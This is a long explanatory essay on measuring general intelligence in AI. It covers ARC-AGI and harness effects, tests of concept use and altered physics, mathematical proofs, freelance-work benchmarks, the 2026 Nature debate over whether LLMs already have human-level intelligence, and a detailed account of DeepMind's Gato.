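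A test can have all these features and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, an English vocabulary test may work well as an intelligence test for English speakers, but it would work poorly for someone who speaks only Finnish.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is how he defines intelligence. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, one "before" and one "after", and a final "before" grid without its partner. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style:

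1. In the first pair, the "before" grid has a blue rectangular outline and one loose red square. In the "after" grid, the inside of the rectangle is red and the loose square is gone.
2. The second pair has a green outline and a loose yellow square. The inside turns yellow and the loose square disappears.
3. The third pair has a loose red square and two outlines, one of which has a gap. Only the closed outline fills with red.
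4. The final grid has three outlines, one with a gap, and a loose orange square.

The answer is to fill the two closed outlines with orange, leave the broken one empty and remove the loose square. Every cell has to be right, so an eloquent description of a nearly correct rule gets no credit. Memorizing this rule would be little help with the next puzzle, because each one has a different rule, as Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*.

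ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, has turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The AI scores come from a table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The scores for people come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

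| Version | People | Best AI score by November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two testers solved each puzzle | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 100% |

Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solvable if two of them succeeded. The human result therefore does not mean that a typical person would score 100%.

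AI scores have risen quickly. ARC Prize reported that in December 2025 the best commercial model solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% at $30 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% eleven months later. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from spring 2026, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

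These games come close to testing whether a model can build a new world model for an unfamiliar problem. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that works similarly, using an openly available model without internet access. The system tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 76% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games.

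### How the setup changes the score

A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept that reasoning and summarized older material to save space. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup to compare different companies' models fairly.

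ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. Astra's best score in September was 62.7% with the standard harness, in a run that cost about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

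Some of the rise since spring therefore probably comes from better harnesses. The adapter seems fairer for judging what a complete system can do, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The standard score better measures how well a model performs when it has to decide for itself what to remember.

### What a high ARC score shows

Much narrower systems can also score respectably. A network with about 7 million parameters got roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize, and Vakde trained another small network from scratch to 44% in an hour and a half. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that uses no neural network. None of these systems can hold a conversation. A moderate ARC score is therefore weak evidence of general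 intelligence, for much the same reason that fluent text is.

Scores near 100% are harder to dismiss, but they may still be partly due to practice. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar ones, and such practice counts against a system under Chollet's definition.

ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Failing such a test is clearer evidence than passing it, because if the best models cannot do a task that people find easy, they lack something that people have, while models that pass may still lack something else. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, called Astra's result impressive but not proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

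ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models, because ten entries in ARC Prize's table share the top score of 98.5%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) calls this saturation. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognize one, so a teacher can learn a lot from a short exam. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that can define a concept can also recognize examples of it. The paper named the failure to do so after Potemkin villages, the fake façades that supposedly hid poverty from a visiting empress.

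Their framework explains when exams work. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a small set of questions such that

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

An exam has good construct validity for people if no person could answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Someone who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a few questions will reveal it. But if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they can answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the concept, and the same exam would have poor construct validity for them.

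The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the 224 definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers then tested whether it could use it:

| Task | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
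| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports 0.55 for the first task because it doubles that error rate, so that random guessing scores 1. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. When asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It then recognized, when asked, that the two words don't rhyme.

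These results show roughly how much evidence a correct definition provides. About 211 of the 224 definitions were correct, and in about 84 of those cases the model then failed to produce a suitable example. Even if the models also failed in all 13 cases where the definition was wrong, 84 of the 97 failures, or 87%, came after a correct definition, as did every success. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15, so for these models a correct definition was almost no evidence that they could produce an example of the concept.

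Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. Students also memorize definitions they cannot apply, so the claim that no human would make these mistakes is stronger than the evidence for it. Some of the psychology questions asked whether Reddit comments showed a particular bias, which experts had to judge.

In another test, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini. But reasoning did not help on every task, as DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, made more editing errors than most of the others. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no published retest on 2026 models.

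### Familiar problems with altered rules

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) gives AI systems data from simulated universes in which a familiar law of physics is slightly different. In one, gravity weakens with distance to the power of about 2.3, instead of the 2 in Newton's law. A system that recites the textbook law will be wrong, however well it explains that law.

The systems made accurate predictions in 8 of 20 runs with altered laws and recovered the right mechanism in 5. Some runs succeeded at one but not the other. All five runs with an altered law of drag predicted well enough to pass, but only one found the correct exponent. With altered gravity, four of five runs found roughly the right exponent, but only one predicted well over a long period. The study had only two completed runs with ordinary physics, both successful, so it cannot yet show how much of the difficulty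 came from altering the laws.

*TempoBench* (2025) gives better evidence of a gap between following a process and explaining it. It reports that leading models got 75% to 96% of steps right when they simulated a system, but did much worse at identifying which conditions caused an outcome. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the true causes, but only about 48% of the conditions they named were causes. With extended reasoning, that share rose to about 65%, but the models missed nearly half of the true causes.

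Models could still fail simple questions in 2026. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a personal newsletter, reports that most of the systems it tested failed an everyday reasoning question. Informal tests like this can show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can do more than write fluently. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from axioms or earlier lines by fixed rules. It rejects a proof with a single error in thousands of lines, however persuasive the wording.

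Unsolved problems also remove the most obvious form of contamination, since nobody has written down a solution for a model to memorize. One example is the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge. Faisal reports that ARC Prize also pointed to OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids moving under an outside force. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice.

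A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means, so mathematicians still have to read the statement themselves. A famous proof shows that a system can succeed, but not how often it fails on similarly hard problems. When a mathematician took part, as with the Riemann hypothesis, they deserve some of the credit.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original, very difficult problems by professional mathematicians, gives a better idea of how often models succeed. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that is hard to guess and that a program can check. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped*. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year. Unlike a proof checker, FrontierMath marks only the answer,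 so a model can get credit for a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests something closer to an ordinary job. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

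The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A floor plan with a missing door or an animation that will not play fails even if its covering note is confident. But human evaluators are less strict than a proof checker and may miss errors in work that looks polished.

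Even the best agent on the index produced work that fell short of the professional's on more than half of the projects. Astra, which had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, failed to match the professional on almost four fifths of them. Difficulty learning the rules of a small game is evidently not the main obstacle to producing work that satisfies a client.

### Uneven ability and general intelligence

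The evidence of weakness and the evidence of strength mostly come from different models. The error rates that Mancoridis and colleagues reported are for systems from 2024 and early 2025, while the major proofs date from 2026. Those error rates are therefore not a reliable description of today's models, but the problem may remain, since a system can be excellent at number theory and still misapply ideas from poetry or psychology. The models of 2026 are still very uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conjecture that had been open for decades, but in the official harness it could barely play the ARC games.

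Whether such a system counts as generally intelligent depends on how the definition treats weak spots. Legg and Hutter's sum over environments and Morris and colleagues' standard of "most" tasks both allow odd failures. But under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a lasting inability to store new memories would rule out AGI however many theorems the system proved. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects, which suggests that it does not meet the standard in OpenAI's charter.

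Under Chollet's definition, failures on altered problems are the strongest evidence against general intelligence, because they suggest that a skill depended on having seen the original problem. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence for general intelligence, since models learned the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them. To compare how efficiently models and people learn, we would also need to know how much similar practice the models had in training.

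People's abilities are uneven too. Most adults could not prove a new theorem, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. But we know from long experience which human abilities go together, so we can safely assume that a person who can prove a famous conjecture could learn a simple puzzle game. That assumption would have been wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness. Success on one kind of task is therefore a less reliable guide to performance on another for a model than for a person.

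## The argument that current models already have general intelligence

Some researchers think current models' record, though uneven, is already good enough to count as general intelligence. The best-known argument for this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* whose subtitle includes the words "the evidence is clear". Its four authors are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments with Jones).

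Others had made similar claims in 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft wrote in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, a slow, unreliable 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

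### The premises

The argument in *Nature* runs roughly as follows:

- **P1.** General intelligence is competence that is both broad, covering areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and deep, meaning strong performance in each.
- **P2.** We attribute it to other people because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
- **P3.** The same standard should apply to machines.
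- **P4.** General intelligence is the best explanation of what current models have done.
- **C.** So current models probably have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson reports for the University of California that Chen and colleagues do not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design or superhuman ability for general intelligence, since no individual person has all of these. Chen states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

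For P4, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary discovery. In February they claimed only the first two for LLMs, and they think requiring the third is too demanding because so few people reach it.

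### Inference to the best explanation

P4 relies on a common form of reasoning called inference to the best explanation. If you come home to a broken window and find a cricket ball on the carpet, you conclude that someone hit a ball through it. A burglar could also have broken the window, but burglars seldom bring cricket balls. In general:

1. Some fact E needs explaining.
2. Hypothesis H would explain E better than any rival we know of.
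3. So H is probably true.

A good explanation makes the evidence likely and was plausible to begin with. The inference can still go wrong, because the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of.

P4 needs care because P1 defines general intelligence as broad competence, which can't be its own cause. Broad competence can still support a prediction about tasks that nobody has tried. If one general ability produced the olympiad medals, the essays and the working programs, it should also help with the next unfamiliar problem. The main rival explanation is that the model has a very large stock of narrower methods, each learned from similar examples. In that case, it would fail on problems unlike those examples.

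### How far the record goes beyond fluency

The first tier is little more than fluency. The second requires more, even though most of it is also text. Olympiad graders, for example, mark a proof on whether it proves the result. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also warn against confusing fluency with intelligence, a mistake they call the "Chauncey Gardiner effect" after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously only because he looks the part.

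Agüera y Arcas now gives language more weight. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. This is close to saying that fluency is enough. But it makes AGI easy to achieve, because a system could be general in his sense and bad at nearly everything.

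In the second tier, creative and practical reasoning depends most on how text reads. A plan for calming an angry customer can look sensible but fail in the shop. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives another example in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, saying that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges, because judges often leave their real reasons, such as views on social policy, out of their written opinions. A commenter replied that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, and scholars like Leiter have published many of those hidden reasons, so a model can learn about them.

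The evidence has also grown since February. Proofs of famous conjectures arguably belong in the third tier, and agents now deliver working software and finished freelance projects. P4 therefore depends less on impressive prose than it did when the comment appeared.

### Objections to the definition

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish prescriptive objections from empirical ones. A prescriptive critic requires a system to have a certain design, whatever it can do, while an empirical critic predicts that a system of this kind will fail at something. The same complaint often comes in both versions, but only the empirical version gives us a reason to expect different performance.

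Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They say it is anthropocentric to insist that intelligence needs a body, since people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, Daniel Story calls this argument "shifty" because their own definition refers to what humans can do. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, the alien can't do it. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, or that "almost all" allows for an exception. Either reply would only clarify their definition, so Story's objection doesn't show that the models are less capable.

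Will Conner makes a more serious version of the objection in the same discussion. He thinks a body matters because it lets a system get feedback from its surroundings and adapt, and he points out that Hawking had a body all his life. On this view, LLMs should do badly wherever they have to explore. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores since the spring weakens that prediction, though those games test exploration on a screen, not in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

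**Agency.** Chen and colleagues grant that LLMs do not form independent goals, but deny that intelligence requires them. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. Conner thinks this position needs much more argument. A commenter on Leiter Reports points out that the analogy leaves out open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task and a general system has to work out what is worth doing.

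Whether a lack of independent goals counts against a model's intelligence depends largely on which goals we mean. A new manager whose boss tells her to sort out the warehouse did not choose that goal, but she has to work out nearly all the steps towards it herself, and nobody thinks she is less intelligent because her boss set the goal. Another commenter on Leiter Reports notes that reasoning models already appear to set subgoals, keep track of them and return to them after a dead end. The commenter also suggests that the lack of independent goals is probably a product choice, since companies want predictable models.

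Whether a system must choose its own ultimate goals is therefore only a question of how general intelligence is defined. An inability to find good subgoals would count against the claim that current models have it, because it would show up on long and loosely specified jobs. Agents have improved quickly at such jobs, but the Remote Labor Index shows that they still often fall short of professionals.

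**Learning from less data.** LLMs need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who takes ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who gets there in a year. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the difference between a baby and an LLM is far larger. The chess masters differ by a factor of ten, while a training set of three trillion tokens contains tens of thousands of times as many words as a child hears. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better.

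The chess example also doesn't address the harder part of the objection. Slow learning doesn't make an existing skill any worse, but general intelligence includes handling new tasks, and a slow learner may never acquire the skills those require. Anyone who accepts Chollet's definition will count slow learning against LLMs whatever they can do. For everyone else, the objection amounts to a prediction that models will fail where examples are scarce, such as on a company's own undocumented procedures. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against that prediction, unless its training included a lot of similar practice.

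*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that current models have it in one sense but not in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Both views are compatible with the facts that Chen and colleagues cite, and they are a good reason to describe what a model can and can't do before arguing about whether to call it generally intelligent.

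### Whether the same standard should apply

P2 is hard to deny, but it leaves out that when we judge a person's intelligence, we already know they are a person. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this point on Daily Nous, arguing that we understand intelligence first from our own case and credit others with it when we have reason to think they produce their results in a similar way. He compares this to looking at an apple in a grocery store. A glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making convincing imitations. The fact that engineers built a system to produce humanlike output is therefore relevant evidence, and using it isn't bias.

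Maudlin is right, and a small calculation shows that his point does not require a double standard. Suppose a candidate passes an exam. The candidate may have general ability, a stock of narrow methods that happens to cover the exam, or neither. Using invented numbers, suppose a candidate with general ability has a 90% chance of passing, and one with neither has a 2% chance. A candidate with narrow methods has a 90% chance of passing a familiar kind of exam but only a 10% chance of passing an unfamiliar one.

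| Candidate and exam | General ability, before | Narrow methods, before | Neither, before | General ability, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, familiar exam | 50% | 1% | 49% | 96% |
| Model, familiar exam | 50% | 40% | 10% | 55% |
| Model, unfamiliar exam | 50% | 40% | 10% | 91% |

The same rule applies in every row. A pass on a familiar exam is much weaker evidence about the model because we know how it might have passed without general ability. P3 is true if it means that the same rules of evidence apply to everyone, but false if it means that the same behaviour always justifies the same conclusion. On the true reading, a pass on an unfamiliar exam can make up for most of the weakness of a pass on a familiar one.

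Maudlin goes further and uses a look-up table like Block's to argue that no output could ever be enough to establish intelligence. Again, this refutes only a definition of intelligence in terms of output. He adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be smaller than the visible universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that exams for people also carry hidden assumptions, including that the candidate has not memorized large parts of the internet. Tests of false belief show how such assumptions can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In a standard story, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is actually full of popcorn, and the model must say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe a version by the psychologist Tomer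 Ullman in which the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but failed altered ones like this, as if it had learned the familiar plot. Later researchers found that many such errors went away when the story spelled out that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The models may therefore have failed the altered tests because they missed what transparency implies, even if they understood beliefs.

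### Rival explanations of the record

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating humans and LLMs as equal black boxes. He says we have no explanation other than intelligence for people's cognitive behaviour, but we do have one for LLMs, "the known generative mechanism itself", which he describes as statistical optimization of token prediction. To establish AGI, he argues, we would need behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

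No computer could pass that test, because a program's output always follows from the program and its input. Even a machine that outdid all of science would fail, though Vannacci says that AGI is not impossible in principle. The known mechanism also explains less than he suggests. Keller and Eisenmann use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the hardware that carries it out. We know an LLM's hardware, its matrix multiplications and its training objective, but we can't predict from them which abilities it will have. We mostly lack an account of the procedures that training produced. Bergen himself says that "we do not understand why we were successful".

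Vannacci's asymmetry is real and supports Maudlin's point about evidence. But predicting tokens is not an alternative to having general intelligence, because a model could predict tokens using one general ability or many narrow ones.

The philosopher Edward Feser argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that LLMs can only simulate intelligence, because AI programs respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning. He compares LLMs to the magicians Penn and Teller. We know that the pair only simulate magic because their methods could not produce the real thing, so we don't need to infer it as the best explanation of the evidence. Feser also calls P1 circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually those that require intelligence. He holds that the essence of intelligence is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning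 from one proposition to another, and that skill at mathematics is only a consequence of it.

Listing the tasks, as the test batteries do, easily fixes the circularity. The analogy with magic is weaker than it looks, because a magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, while a model that writes a valid proof has produced a real one. The model may still lack something, such as a grasp of what the symbols mean, but Feser names no task at which a good enough simulation would have to fail. He says that when AI programs slip up, more data may fix the problem and produce a more convincing simulation. His objection, like Searle's, is compatible with any level of performance, so it affects only the choice of definition.

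Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the argument assumes functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He would say only that a model behaves as if it knows the law. This objection too concerns the definition, and he admits that the distinction is hard to draw for programming, since code either runs or doesn't. His other objection does challenge the conclusion. He argues that developers have turned the signs of intelligence into a "design brief", and that it is circular to build and judge a system by the same tests. This objection is strong for conversation and popular benchmarks, but weak for mathematical problems that nobody had solved before.

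*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on another reply in *Nature*. It describes an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models stayed confident even when the input flagged the uncertainty. Anyone who looked only at the final ratings would miss that they came from different processes. But the difference did show in behaviour, so P2's method can catch such cases if the questions are good enough.

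Quattrociocchi and colleagues also said that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend heavily on human help. They dismissed recent AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as quick recombinations of existing techniques, and noted that some of those problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. A mathematician has since worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which did not stay open because it was obscure. Their remarks on long tasks are also out of date, but their point about human help still applies.

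The best evidence for the narrow-methods explanation is that small changes to a problem can make models get it wrong. The Yale Review cites a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 190, even if five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. Ilya Sutskever said the same year that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The experiment is too old to show how today's models would do, but this kind of failure counts against P4 under any definition that includes new tasks.

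The record in P4 also combines the work of several systems, unlike a person's record. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that an internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then formalized and checked. A list of everything AI has achieved this year therefore doesn't establish that any single model has all the abilities involved. AGI Society also checked Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Turing, and found no direct results for Astra on some of the abilities they cover.

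## What Gato was and what it showed

DeepMind's Gato, presented in May 2022, combined very different abilities in one network, whereas AI's record in 2026 is the work of several models. Gato used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas was discussing Gato when he made his remark about scale.

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) asked whether one network could become capable at many tasks and then learn more from a little extra data. They called Gato a generalist agent, meaning one network with one set of parameters that acts in many environments or bodies. Such an agent could still be a collection of separate skills, so transfer would be better evidence of general intelligence than breadth. An agent shows transfer if training on some tasks makes it better at others, and negative transfer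 if that training makes it worse at them.

### One sequence for text, pictures and movements

Gato is a Transformer, and it handles everything it reads or does as one sequence of tokens. Each kind of data enters the sequence in its own way:

- Text becomes pieces from a list of 32,000, numbered 0 to 31,999.
- Images become squares of 16 by 16 pixels, taken row by row. A small image network turns each square directly into a vector, so these tokens have no number.
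- Button presses and other discrete choices become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint movements and other continuous values go into one of 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1. The software then adds 32,000 to the bin number, so that it can't clash with a piece of text.

Suppose the command to one joint of a robot arm is 0.5. The range from −1 to 1 is divided into 1,024 bins, so each bin is 1/512 wide, and 0.5 is 1.5 above the bottom of the range. Since 1.5 × 512 = 768, the command falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,000 + 768 = 32,768. When Gato produces token 32,768, the software reverses these steps and sends the joint a command of about 0.5.

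Sensor readings can lie far outside this range, so the software compresses them first:

F(x) = sign(x) × log(100 × |x| + 1) ÷ log(25,601)

A joint speed of 5, for example, becomes 0.612, which falls in bin 825 and gives token 32,825. The logarithm spreads small values over more bins, since most readings lie close together in that range.

For each moment, the sequence lists what the agent observed, then a separator, then the action it took. Gato's context, the stretch of sequence it can take into account at once, is 1,024 tokens, which is very short for a robot. The block-stacking arm has two cameras, and each image is divided into 64 squares, so the context holds fewer than eight moments, or under 0.4 seconds of movement.

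### Learning to copy an expert

Training works as it does for a language model, except that a mask decides which tokens count. For one sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, and so on, the loss is:

loss = −Σ m(l) × log P(s_l | s₁, …, s_(l−1)), summed over every position l

The mask m(l) is 1 if the token at position l is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 if it is an image square or a sensor reading. If a moment consists of 128 image squares, some joint readings and two action tokens, and the network gives those action tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the moment adds 0.51 + 2.30 = 2.81 to the loss. The images affect the loss only by helping the network predict the action.

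Gato therefore learned what an expert would do next, but nothing in its training directly rewarded it for predicting the result. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes a policy, which chooses an action, from a forward model, which predicts the action's consequences. He adds that a good policy often has to capture implicitly some of how the environment works. The Othello network, for example, learned to represent the board although it was trained only on moves.

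Many of Gato's tasks look alike at the start. The same simulated arm faces the same table whether the job is to open a drawer or to close it. Instead of giving each task a label, the researchers began a quarter of the training sequences with an extract from another recording of the same task. Half of these extracts came from the end of the recording, which often shows what the finished job looks like. To run Gato on a task, they used a similar prompt:

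1. The software converts the beginning of a successful demonstration into tokens.
2. The game or robot supplies an observation, and the software adds it to the sequence.
3. Gato samples the action one token at a time.
4. The software turns those tokens into a button press or a set of joint commands and carries it out.
5. The game or robot supplies the next observation, and the cycle repeats.

Gato had 1.18 billion parameters, while PaLM, a language model that Google published in the same year, had 540 billion. Gato was trained on about 520 billion tokens over four days. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/25,000 of what the largest runs of 2025 probably used.

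The researchers kept Gato small because the robot arm needs 20 commands a second. On the real arm, they also cut the context to a single step and had the network produce all parts of a command at once. Each command still took about a hundredth of a second longer than the twentieth of a second available.

### The 604 tasks

Gato's 604 tasks consisted of 596 control tasks and 8 datasets of text or captioned images. Control data made up 85% of its training, and plain text only 6.7%.

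Specialist agents produced most of the control data. For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its games. DeepMind discarded recordings that scored below 80% of the expert level and trained Gato to imitate the rest. Gato never explored a game for itself or learned from its own mistakes. Something else had to solve each control task before Gato could learn it, which makes Gato a poor example of intelligence in Chollet's sense of learning new skills efficiently.

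Counting 604 tasks also overstates their variety. DeepMind Lab, a single 3D environment, supplied 254 of the control tasks. Another 110 came from four versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies: one with direct readings of the joints, one with camera images, and two with different degrees of random change to the body. Together, DeepMind Lab and the Control Suite supplied 61% of the control tasks.

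### How well Gato performed

In simulated environments, a score of 0 means random play and 100 means the level of the expert that Gato imitated. Reed and colleagues report that Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. Its averages varied widely:

| Environment | Tasks | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab (exploring 3D rooms) | 254 | 91.4 |
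| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
| DeepMind Manipulation Playground (simulated robot arm) | 4 | 83.8 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 1 | 68.0 |
| Control Suite, with joint readings | 30 | 63.6 |
| Modular RL (walking bodies with limbs missing) | 38 | 62.9 |
| Procgen (video games with changing levels) | 16 | 60.8 |
| Block stacking in simulation | 1 | 58.0 |
| Atari, extra set | 28 | 57.8 |
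| Atari, main set | 51 | 30.9 |
| Control Suite, with camera images | 28 | 26.3 |

The headline figure depends heavily on DeepMind Lab, which probably provides about half of the 450 tasks. If each row of the table counts equally, the average is 65. Gato was also much worse at controlling simulated bodies from camera images than from direct readings of their joints.

On the main Atari set, Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 games and more than doubled the human score in 11. A network of the same size that trained only on Atari reached the human average in 44. In the other seven games, the experts it learned from were also below that level. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would close the gap. That is plausible if the tasks were competing for too few parameters, but the main Atari set also made up less than a tenth of Gato's training, so Gato may have trained too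 little on those games. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

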